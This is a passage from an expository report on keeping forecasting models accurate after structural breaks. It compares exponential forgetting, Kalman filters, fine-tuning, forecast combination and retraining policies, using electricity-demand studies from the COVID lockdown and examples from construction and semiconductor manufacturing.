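The main objection to all this work is that a simulator contains only the shocks and connections its author thought of. Even ordinary features can be missing. The simulated series in *SynForecast* led to very poor hourly forecasts, and the developers traced most of the problem to a lack of daily cycles. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical strength of the daily pattern was 0.03 in the simulated series and 0.92 in the real ones. Adding daily and weekly cycles cut the error by 43% to 63%, though the forecasts were still worse than repeating the value from a day earlier. The developers could diagnose this because they had real hourly data to compare with, which nobody has for a disruption that hasn't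 happened.

A common reply is that a scenario needs only to be plausible to expose a weakness. Suppose the three-activity project has a deadline of 26 weeks. If nothing else is late, the project will miss the deadline whenever steel takes more than 18 weeks to arrive. The planner doesn't need to know whether a fire, a strike or a pandemic would cause the delay, because ordering the steel earlier would help in every case.

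The UK lockdown simulation gives this reply some support. It took its estimates of consumer behaviour from a pandemic scenario that the US Congressional Budget Office wrote in 2006. The scenario predicted that healthcare spending would rise, but it fell, and the scenario missed the rise in grocery sales. However, it correctly predicted that travel, recreation and hospitality would suffer most, and the simulation's forecast for the whole economy was still accurate.

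However, the reply works only if the real shock acts through something in the simulation. Simulating the three-activity schedule can't show that the project depends on a single crane driver. Nor can we tell how likely the damage is from a scenario being plausible. In the earlier example, the chance of a 32-week project was 8% because the chance of a shortage was set at 20%. It would fall to about 3% if the chance of a shortage were 5%, and rise to 15% if it were 40%. A contractor can use the simulation to compare ways of protecting the project, but needs other evidence to decide how much to spend on them.

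This problem is more serious for forecasting models trained on simulated histories, because they also learn how often breaks occur. In the earlier depot example, a fifth of sudden drops in sales were permanent, and the average forecast for a year ahead was about 92 pallets a month. If half the drops in the simulated training data were permanent, the forecast would be about 80. A planner can rerun a schedule with several probabilities in minutes, but changing what a trained network has learned about the frequency of breaks may require retraining it on new simulated data.

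## How well do models that keep learning adapt to a break?

When neither past data nor a simulation has prepared a model for a break, forecasters can still update the model using the outcomes that follow. Continual learning means updating a model as new observations arrive while keeping what is still useful from the old ones.

### Exponential forgetting

Suppose a contractor forecasts every project's delay with a single number, and after each project moves that number part of the way towards the latest outcome:

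$$\text{new forecast} = \text{old forecast} + r \times (\text{outcome} - \text{old forecast})$$

With r = 1, this is the naive forecast. With a smaller r, each outcome's weight is multiplied by 1 − r whenever another project finishes, which is why statisticians call the method exponential forgetting. If the average delay jumps from 50 to 110 days, the error after n updates is 60(1 − r)ⁿ. After five updates, the error is about 35 days with r = 0.1 and about 10 days with r = 0.3.

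The faster rate also makes the forecast noisier. If individual delays have a standard deviation of 10 days, random variation moves the forecast by about 2.3 days at a rate of 0.1 and 4.2 days at 0.3. The typical error in calm years is then 10.3 days at the slower rate and 10.8 at the faster one. This increase is small compared with the benefit of recovering sooner, but it affects the contractor's forecasts every month. A single freak delay of 110 days also raises the next forecast by 18 days at the faster rate, compared with 6 at the slower one.

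The same idea works for a model with inputs. The forecaster refits the coefficients after every outcome and gives each past case a weight that shrinks exponentially with its age.

### A rate that changes when it needs to

Ideally, the rate would be high just after a break and low the rest of the time. The Kalman filter can do this. It assumes that the outcome is a coefficient θ times an input x, plus noise with variance σ², and that θ itself takes a small random step, with variance Q, between outcomes. The filter tracks an estimate of θ and a variance P, which measures how uncertain that estimate is. Each outcome updates both:

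$$K_t = \frac{P_t\,x_t}{x_t^2 P_t + \sigma^2}$$

$$\hat\theta_{t+1} = \hat\theta_t + K_t\,(y_t - \hat\theta_t x_t)$$

$$P_{t+1} = (1 - K_t x_t)\,P_t + Q$$

The gain K has the same role as the rate r. It is high when the uncertainty in the estimate is large compared with the noise. Setting Q to zero means assuming that the coefficient never changes, so the gain shrinks towards zero as data accumulate. For a model with several coefficients, P and Q become matrices.

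To forecast the average delay, the contractor can set x to 1. With σ² = 100 and Q = 1.1, the gain settles at 0.1, and the filter is the same as exponential forgetting at that rate. If the contractor hears that a steel mill has closed and raises Q to 3,600 (the square of 60 days) for one step, P jumps from about 11 to about 3,610 and the gain rises to 0.97. Over the next three outcomes the gain falls to 0.50, 0.34 and 0.26, so the filter roughly averages all the outcomes since the break. The table shows the forecasts if every new project is 110 days late.

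| New outcomes so far | Rate of 0.1 | Rate of 0.3 | Filter with a break |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 56 | 68 | 108 |
| 2 | 61 | 81 | 109 |
| 5 | 75 | 100 | 110 |

The contractor has to raise the right variance. If it raised the noise variance σ² to 3,600 instead of raising Q, the gain would be 0.003 and the forecast would stay at 50. That is appropriate for a freak month, and Lenza and Primiceri treat the pandemic months similarly. If the change is lasting, the contractor needs to raise Q. A CUSUM alarm can suggest when the change began, but it doesn't show which variance to raise.

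### Fine-tuning and combining forecasters

Fine-tuning starts from the old model's coefficients and adjusts them in small steps that reduce the squared error on recent data. The forecaster stops before the model fits the few new observations exactly. If each step closes 2% of the remaining gap between the old average delay of 50 days and a new one of 110, the estimate is 88 days after 50 steps and 102 after 100. Taking more steps therefore has much the same effect as forgetting old data faster.

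A forecaster can also run several models side by side and average their forecasts, giving more weight to those that have done well recently. In a simple version, the weight of model j depends on its total past error $L_j$:

$$w_j = \frac{e^{-\eta L_j}}{\sum_i e^{-\eta L_i}}$$

Suppose η is 0.02 per day of error, and a fixed model and an adaptive one start with equal weights. In a shortage, the fixed model misses by 60 days each month and the adaptive one by 20. The adaptive model's weight rises to 69% after one month and 92% after three. But if the fixed model had accumulated 120 fewer days of error than the adaptive one during calm years, it would enter the shortage with 92% of the weight, and the adaptive model would need three months to reach equal weight. More advanced schemes adjust η over time.

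Because the weights are positive and add up to 1, the combined forecast lies between the lowest and highest individual forecasts. If every model overestimates demand, so does the combined forecast.

### The French lockdown

Obst and colleagues, who work for the electricity company EDF, tested all these methods on French electricity demand in 2020. They began with a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds a separate smooth curve for each input, such as temperature or the time of year. The model also used the day of the week and the demand one day and one week earlier. They fitted 48 models, one for each half-hour of the day, to data from 2012 to August 2019.

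A few days of lockdown data can't determine the shape of all the curves in a model. The team therefore froze the curves and let the Kalman filter adjust only one multiplier for each, or about ten numbers per model. The filter could halve the effect of temperature, for example, but not change the shape of the temperature curve. In some versions, the team also raised the state variance Q once, on 16 March, when behaviour had already begun to change. Fine-tuning, by contrast, adjusted all the coefficients.

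The table gives the MAPE in three periods. The versions with a dash either didn't exist before the lockdown or were identical to another version.

| Method | September 2019 to 15 March | 16 March to 15 April | 16 April to 7 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed GAM | 1.39% | 4.83% | 3.12% |
| Exponential forgetting | 1.26% | 3.94% | 1.97% |
| Filter, constant coefficients | 1.38% | 4.81% | 2.85% |
| The same, with a break | – | 2.79% | 1.59% |
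| Filter, changing coefficients | 1.26% | 3.66% | 1.89% |
| The same, with a break | – | 2.73% | 1.62% |
| Fine-tuning | – | 2.78% | 1.80% |
| Combination | 1.28% | 2.54% | 1.49% |

Raising the variance at the right moment mattered more than the choice of filter. Without this increase, the filter with constant coefficients was hardly better than the fixed model, because eight years of earlier data had made its gain tiny. With the increase, it nearly matched the filter with changing coefficients. The team could supply the date because the start of France's lockdown was public knowledge, whereas a contractor may not learn that a mill has closed until deliveries fail.

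Even the combination's error was twice its normal level in the first month. It was close to normal from mid-April, when demand had also become more stable. The team used actual temperatures instead of weather forecasts, so errors in live use would have been somewhat larger in every period.

During the lockdown, every day's demand began to look like a Saturday's, so the team added to the combination a version of the GAM that treated every day as a Saturday. On its own, this forecaster had an error of 6.09% in the first month, worse than the fixed model's. But it underestimated demand while the others overestimated it, and including it cut the combination's error from 3.01% to 2.54%. From mid-April, when the other models had adapted, including it raised the combination's error slightly, from 1.44% to 1.49%. The team added this forecaster after seeing the shape of lockdown demand, although someone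 at the time might well have guessed that shape.

### One week of warning from Italy

Italy locked down on 9 March, about a week before France. The team fitted a similar model to Italian demand, fine-tuned it on data from the end of February onwards, and added the resulting change in the coefficients to the French model:

$$\hat\beta_{\text{France}} = \hat\beta_{\text{France, old}} + \rho\,(\hat\beta_{\text{Italy, new}} - \hat\beta_{\text{Italy, old}})$$

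The factor ρ is the ratio of French to Italian consumption. This gave the French model an estimate of the lockdown's effect before France had any lockdown data. On 16 and 17 March, its typical error was 1,984 MW, compared with 3,005 MW for the fixed model and 2,674 MW for the filter with changing coefficients and a break.

The correction based on Italian data lost its advantage because Italian demand recovered faster than French demand. From mid-April, the model using it had a MAPE of 6.09%, about twice the fixed model's. Fine-tuning that model on French data as well reduced its error to 1.72%, about the same as fine-tuning without the Italian data. The Italian data were therefore most useful in the first days, before methods that need local outcomes could help.

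### The competition after the lockdown

In early 2021, the engineering association IEEE hosted a competition to forecast a city's hourly electricity demand 16 to 40 hours ahead. The test ran for 30 days from 18 January. *State-Space Models Win the IEEE DataPort Competition* describes the winning entry, by de Vilmarest and Goude (2021), who had both worked on the French study. The entry's average error was 10.84 MW, about 1% of the city's average demand.

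The table shows the mean absolute error, in MW, of four models under different ways of updating them. Every version also includes a correction based on the latest hourly errors.

| Way of updating | Past demand only | Linear regression | GAM | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None since January 2020 | 14.6 | 22.8 | 22.7 | 16.7 |
| Filter, constant coefficients | 20.5 | 15.7 | 17.0 | 22.9 |
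| The same, with a break in March 2020 | 27.9 | 14.4 | 28.4 | 35.4 |
| Filter, changing coefficients | 14.4 | 14.9 | 15.3 | 13.0 |
| The same, with a break in March 2020 | 16.2 | 13.6 | 14.3 | 12.3 |
| Filter, fast-changing coefficients | 14.3 | 11.2 | 12.4 | 12.4 |

The filter with constant coefficients and a break, which had done well in the French lockdown, now made three of the four models less accurate than they were with no updating. This is probably because it gave every day since March 2020 equal weight, so by January it was still averaging in the spring lockdown. Demand had kept changing, and a single break is suited to only one change. The best results mostly came from letting the coefficients change quickly all the time. A newer filter that estimates both variances from the data did almost as well (12.7 MW for the GAM) without being given the date of the break.

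The model that used only past demand gained almost nothing from updating, because recent demand already reflected the new conditions. Combining all the filters and models gave an error of 10.9 MW, slightly lower than that of the best single one.

De Vilmarest and Goude kept changing their method by hand during the competition, but this didn't help. One day they relied entirely on the model that had done best the week before. They later calculated that their first method, left unchanged, would have had an error of 10.51 MW.

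*Smoothed Bernstein Online Aggregation for Day-Ahead Electricity Demand Forecasting* (Ziel, 2021) describes the entry that came third, though the top three were not significantly different. Ziel fitted each type of model to eight lengths of history, from 28 to 1,123 days, and weighted the forecasts by their past performance. Models fitted to short histories adapt quickly, while the long histories contain several winters and summers, so combining the forecasts avoids having to choose one length. But Ziel began training the weights in June 2020, when the hardest shutdown seemed to be over. The competition began ten months after the break, so neither entry's score shows how it would have done in the first weeks.

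### A second shock in France

High energy prices and a government energy-saving campaign caused another break in the winter of 2022–2023, when French electricity demand fell about 10.6% below the level expected from the weather and the calendar. *Human spatial dynamics for electricity demand forecasting* (Doumèche, Allioux and colleagues, 2023) tested similar methods on this period and also tried adding an index of how many people were at work, calculated from mobile-phone data.

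| Method | MAPE | MAPE with the phone data |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed GAM | 3.5% | 3.3% |
| Filter, constant coefficients | 3.1% | 2.5% |
| Filter, changing coefficients | 1.9% | 1.7% |
| Combination | 1.8% | 1.6% |

Updating the model roughly halved its error. The phone data improved the fixed model only slightly, so it was no substitute for updating, though it helped the adaptive models too. The test is useful because the methods existed before this crisis, which had quite different causes from the lockdown.

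Tests elsewhere had similar results. *Continually learning out-of-distribution spatiotemporal data for robust energy forecasting* (2023) found that continual learning improved every model tested on Melbourne buildings, both before and after the first lockdown. *Navigating Out-of-Distribution Electricity Load Forecasting during COVID-19* (Prabowo, Chen and colleagues, 2023) shows that demand in one group of Melbourne buildings did not fully return to its old pattern after that lockdown. *Adaptive Probabilistic Forecasting of Electricity (Net-)Load* (2023) reports substantial gains in Great Britain and seven US cities, for both forecast ranges and single-figure forecasts.

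### When to retrain

A Kalman filter updates a few numbers almost instantly. Retraining a whole model takes more computing time, and in a bank or a large firm someone also has to check and approve the new version.

In calm conditions, frequent retraining may bring little benefit. In *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, Zanotti (2025) tested ten types of global model, each trained on all the products together, on the sales of tens of thousands of products. Retraining less often saved computing time without reducing accuracy. In a follow-up, *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, Zanotti (2025) found that a full year without retraining raised the error of single-number forecasts by less than 5%. Forecast ranges lost more accuracy than single-number forecasts did. With less frequent retraining, forecasts for the same date also changed less from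 one week to the next, which makes planning easier.

These models still received the latest sales as inputs, so they could follow a change in the level of demand without retraining. Models fitted to one product at a time became steadily less accurate as the gap between updates grew. Zanotti limits the conclusion to cases where the process generating the data is relatively stable, so it isn't evidence against retraining after a break.

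Another option is to retrain only when the data have changed. Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, compared four policies on 1.35 million loans, using a model that predicts which borrowers will default. They assumed that retraining costs 5 units and recalibration costs 1. Recalibration adjusts the predicted probabilities but leaves the ranking of borrowers unchanged. The triggered policy did nothing after a small change in the inputs, recalibrated after a moderate one if the probabilities had become inaccurate, and retrained after a large one.

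| Policy, 2010–2018 | AUC | Average yearly change in performance | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.608 | 0.032 | 0 |
| Recalibrate every year | 0.608 | 0.042 | 9 |
| Retrain every year | 0.661 | 0.031 | 45 |
| Update when triggered | 0.641 | 0.029 | 12 |

The triggered policy achieved about 60% of yearly retraining's gain in AUC, at about a quarter of the cost. Its performance also changed the least from year to year, but the uncertainty intervals for all four policies overlap, so that difference may be due to chance. Rahman and Tabassum chose the trigger's thresholds using the same nine years of data they tested it on. A lender in 2010 could not have done this and would probably have chosen less suitable thresholds.

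The saving also depends on the assumed prices, and would be smaller if retraining cost only twice as much as recalibration. The test may overstate how well yearly retraining works, because the model for 2015 learned from loans issued up to the end of 2014. A loan issued that December would hardly have had time to default by January.

### Which history to keep

Exponential forgetting favours the most recent data, although records from an earlier steel shortage may be more useful in a new one.

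Masserano, Rangapuram and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Sampling for Probabilistic Forecasting under Distribution Shift*, developed a method that searches for the useful periods:

1. Train a neural network on the whole history.
2. Set aside the most recent stretch of data.
3. Try different ways of sampling the rest, for example mostly from the last few months or from two separate periods. For each, retrain a small part of the network and measure its error on the stretch set aside.
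4. Keep the sampling pattern with the lowest error.

On artificial data, the method learned to sample from an old disturbance when it had recently returned, and to avoid the disturbances once they were over. On five real datasets, it reduced the error by an average of 8.4%, with significant gains on three. Most of this reduction came from retraining part of the network, which reduced the error by 6.7% even with ordinary sampling. Choosing which history to sample helped most on a dataset of Covid deaths, where it cut the error from 0.088 to 0.074, but it increased the error on taxi data.

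The method relies on the latest data resembling the forecast period. Masserano and colleagues state that it can't help when the shift occurs only in that period. Like the Kalman filter, it needs some training data from the new regime before it can adapt.

### When new learning erases the old

Retraining a model only on new data can erase what it learned earlier, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. This matters if the old conditions may return. For example, a retailer's model that has fully adapted to a lockdown may forecast poorly once the shops reopen.

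In *Foundation vs. Specialized Models*, Karaouli, Coquenet and colleagues (2025) measured the problem by training models on four French energy series in turn: residential consumption, solar power, one household's consumption and wind power. The models were SAMformer, a small network with about 100,000 parameters, and three pretrained models with between 28 and 500 million. They also tested a remedy called replay, which stores a sample of old cases with the model's forecasts for them, then penalizes the model during later training if those forecasts change.

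The table gives the error on the first series, residential consumption, in standardised units.

| Model | Just after learning it | After learning the other three | The same, with replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAMformer | 1.66 | 2.69 | 1.75 |
| Chronos-small | 1.87 | 2.82 | 1.79 |
| Chronos-2 | 1.83 | 2.48 | 1.86 |
| TimesFM | 1.82 | 2.47 | 1.65 |

Every model forgot some of what it had learned earlier, and replay prevented nearly all of this forgetting. With replay, the small network was about as accurate across the four series as models up to 5,000 times its size.

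However, replay can also make it harder for a model to learn from new data. On a set of artificial series that differed more sharply, SAMformer's error on the newest series was 1.20 without replay and 2.09 with it. After a lasting break, a forecaster cares mostly about the newest data, so replay could slow recovery, but it is much more attractive if the shock is temporary. The experiment doesn't test either case directly, because it switched between different series instead of following one series through a break.

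The French filter avoided much of this problem more simply, by keeping its curves frozen. A month of lockdown could change how strongly temperature affected demand, but not the shape of the relation.

### A frozen model with small corrections

Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026), a team that includes Samsung engineers, use a similar design for semiconductor manufacturing in *Streaming Virtual Metrology via Lightweight Adaptation under Temporal Distribution Shifts*. Their system estimates a tiny dimension on each silicon wafer from sensor readings, since measuring it directly is slow and expensive. Maintenance and ageing equipment change how the readings relate to the dimension.

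The estimate is the sum of three parts. The first comes from a linear regression that stays fixed after training. The second is a correction based on the inputs most closely related to the regression's past errors, with weights that change slightly after every wafer. The third corrects for bias by combining running averages of recent errors for the whole factory, each machine and each processing chamber, plus a faster term for abrupt shifts.

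The team trained the system on the earliest quarter of the wafers and kept the latest 60% for a final test. The table gives the typical error on the test wafers.

| Method | First dataset (899 wafers) | Second dataset (5,798 wafers) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed linear regression | 1.297 | 1.138 |
| Best fixed model | 1.292 | 0.869 |
| Best earlier adaptive method | 0.231 | 0.810 |
| New system | 0.210 | 0.796 |
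| New system without the bias correction | 1.233 | 1.131 |

In the first dataset, the dimension shifted abruptly, and adaptive updating cut the error by more than 80%. In an earlier test period, the new system had been only about 4% better than the fixed regression. Removing the bias correction eliminated nearly all the gain on both datasets. This correction is a more elaborate form of the intercept correction that economists use after a location shift. The team didn't test the correction without its second part, so it's unclear how much that part adds. Replacing the regression or changing the update rule more than tripled the error on the first dataset, which suggests that the result there is sensitive to design details.

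The test also gives the system more feedback than a factory normally would, because it assumes that each wafer's true dimension is known before the system estimates the next one. Choi and colleagues note that factories usually measure only a sample of wafers, and if they measured every one immediately, they would have little need for the estimates.

### Why electricity suits these methods and construction doesn't

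Each of the 48 French models received a new outcome every day, so five updates took five days. In the first month of lockdown, each model had 31 outcomes to use in adjusting about ten numbers. A contractor that finishes one project a month would need more than two and a half years to collect 31 outcomes.

Project outcomes also arrive late. Suppose the contractor starts a one-year project every month, and a shortage that begins in January 2020 delays each one by 60 days. The project that starts that month finishes about 14 months after the break, and the fifth finishes about 18 months after it. Even at a rate of 0.3, the forecast is still about 10 days too low at that point, and the shortage may be over by then.

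One project differs from another much more than one Tuesday differs from another. If individual delays had a standard deviation of 60 days instead of 10, the average of the first five outcomes would have a typical error of about 27 days, and even a filter that knew exactly when the break happened could not do much better. Several firms could reduce this noise by pooling their records, but they would still have to wait for the projects to finish.

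A contractor can get more from these methods by applying them to data that arrive often. If it asks its suppliers every week how long steel will take to arrive, a filter can update its estimate five times in five weeks, and the contractor can put the new delivery time into its schedule. Suppliers' quotes may be too optimistic in a shortage, so the contractor should also compare them with actual deliveries. Records from a region where the shortage began earlier could help in the first weeks, as the Italian data did in France, until conditions in the two regions diverge.
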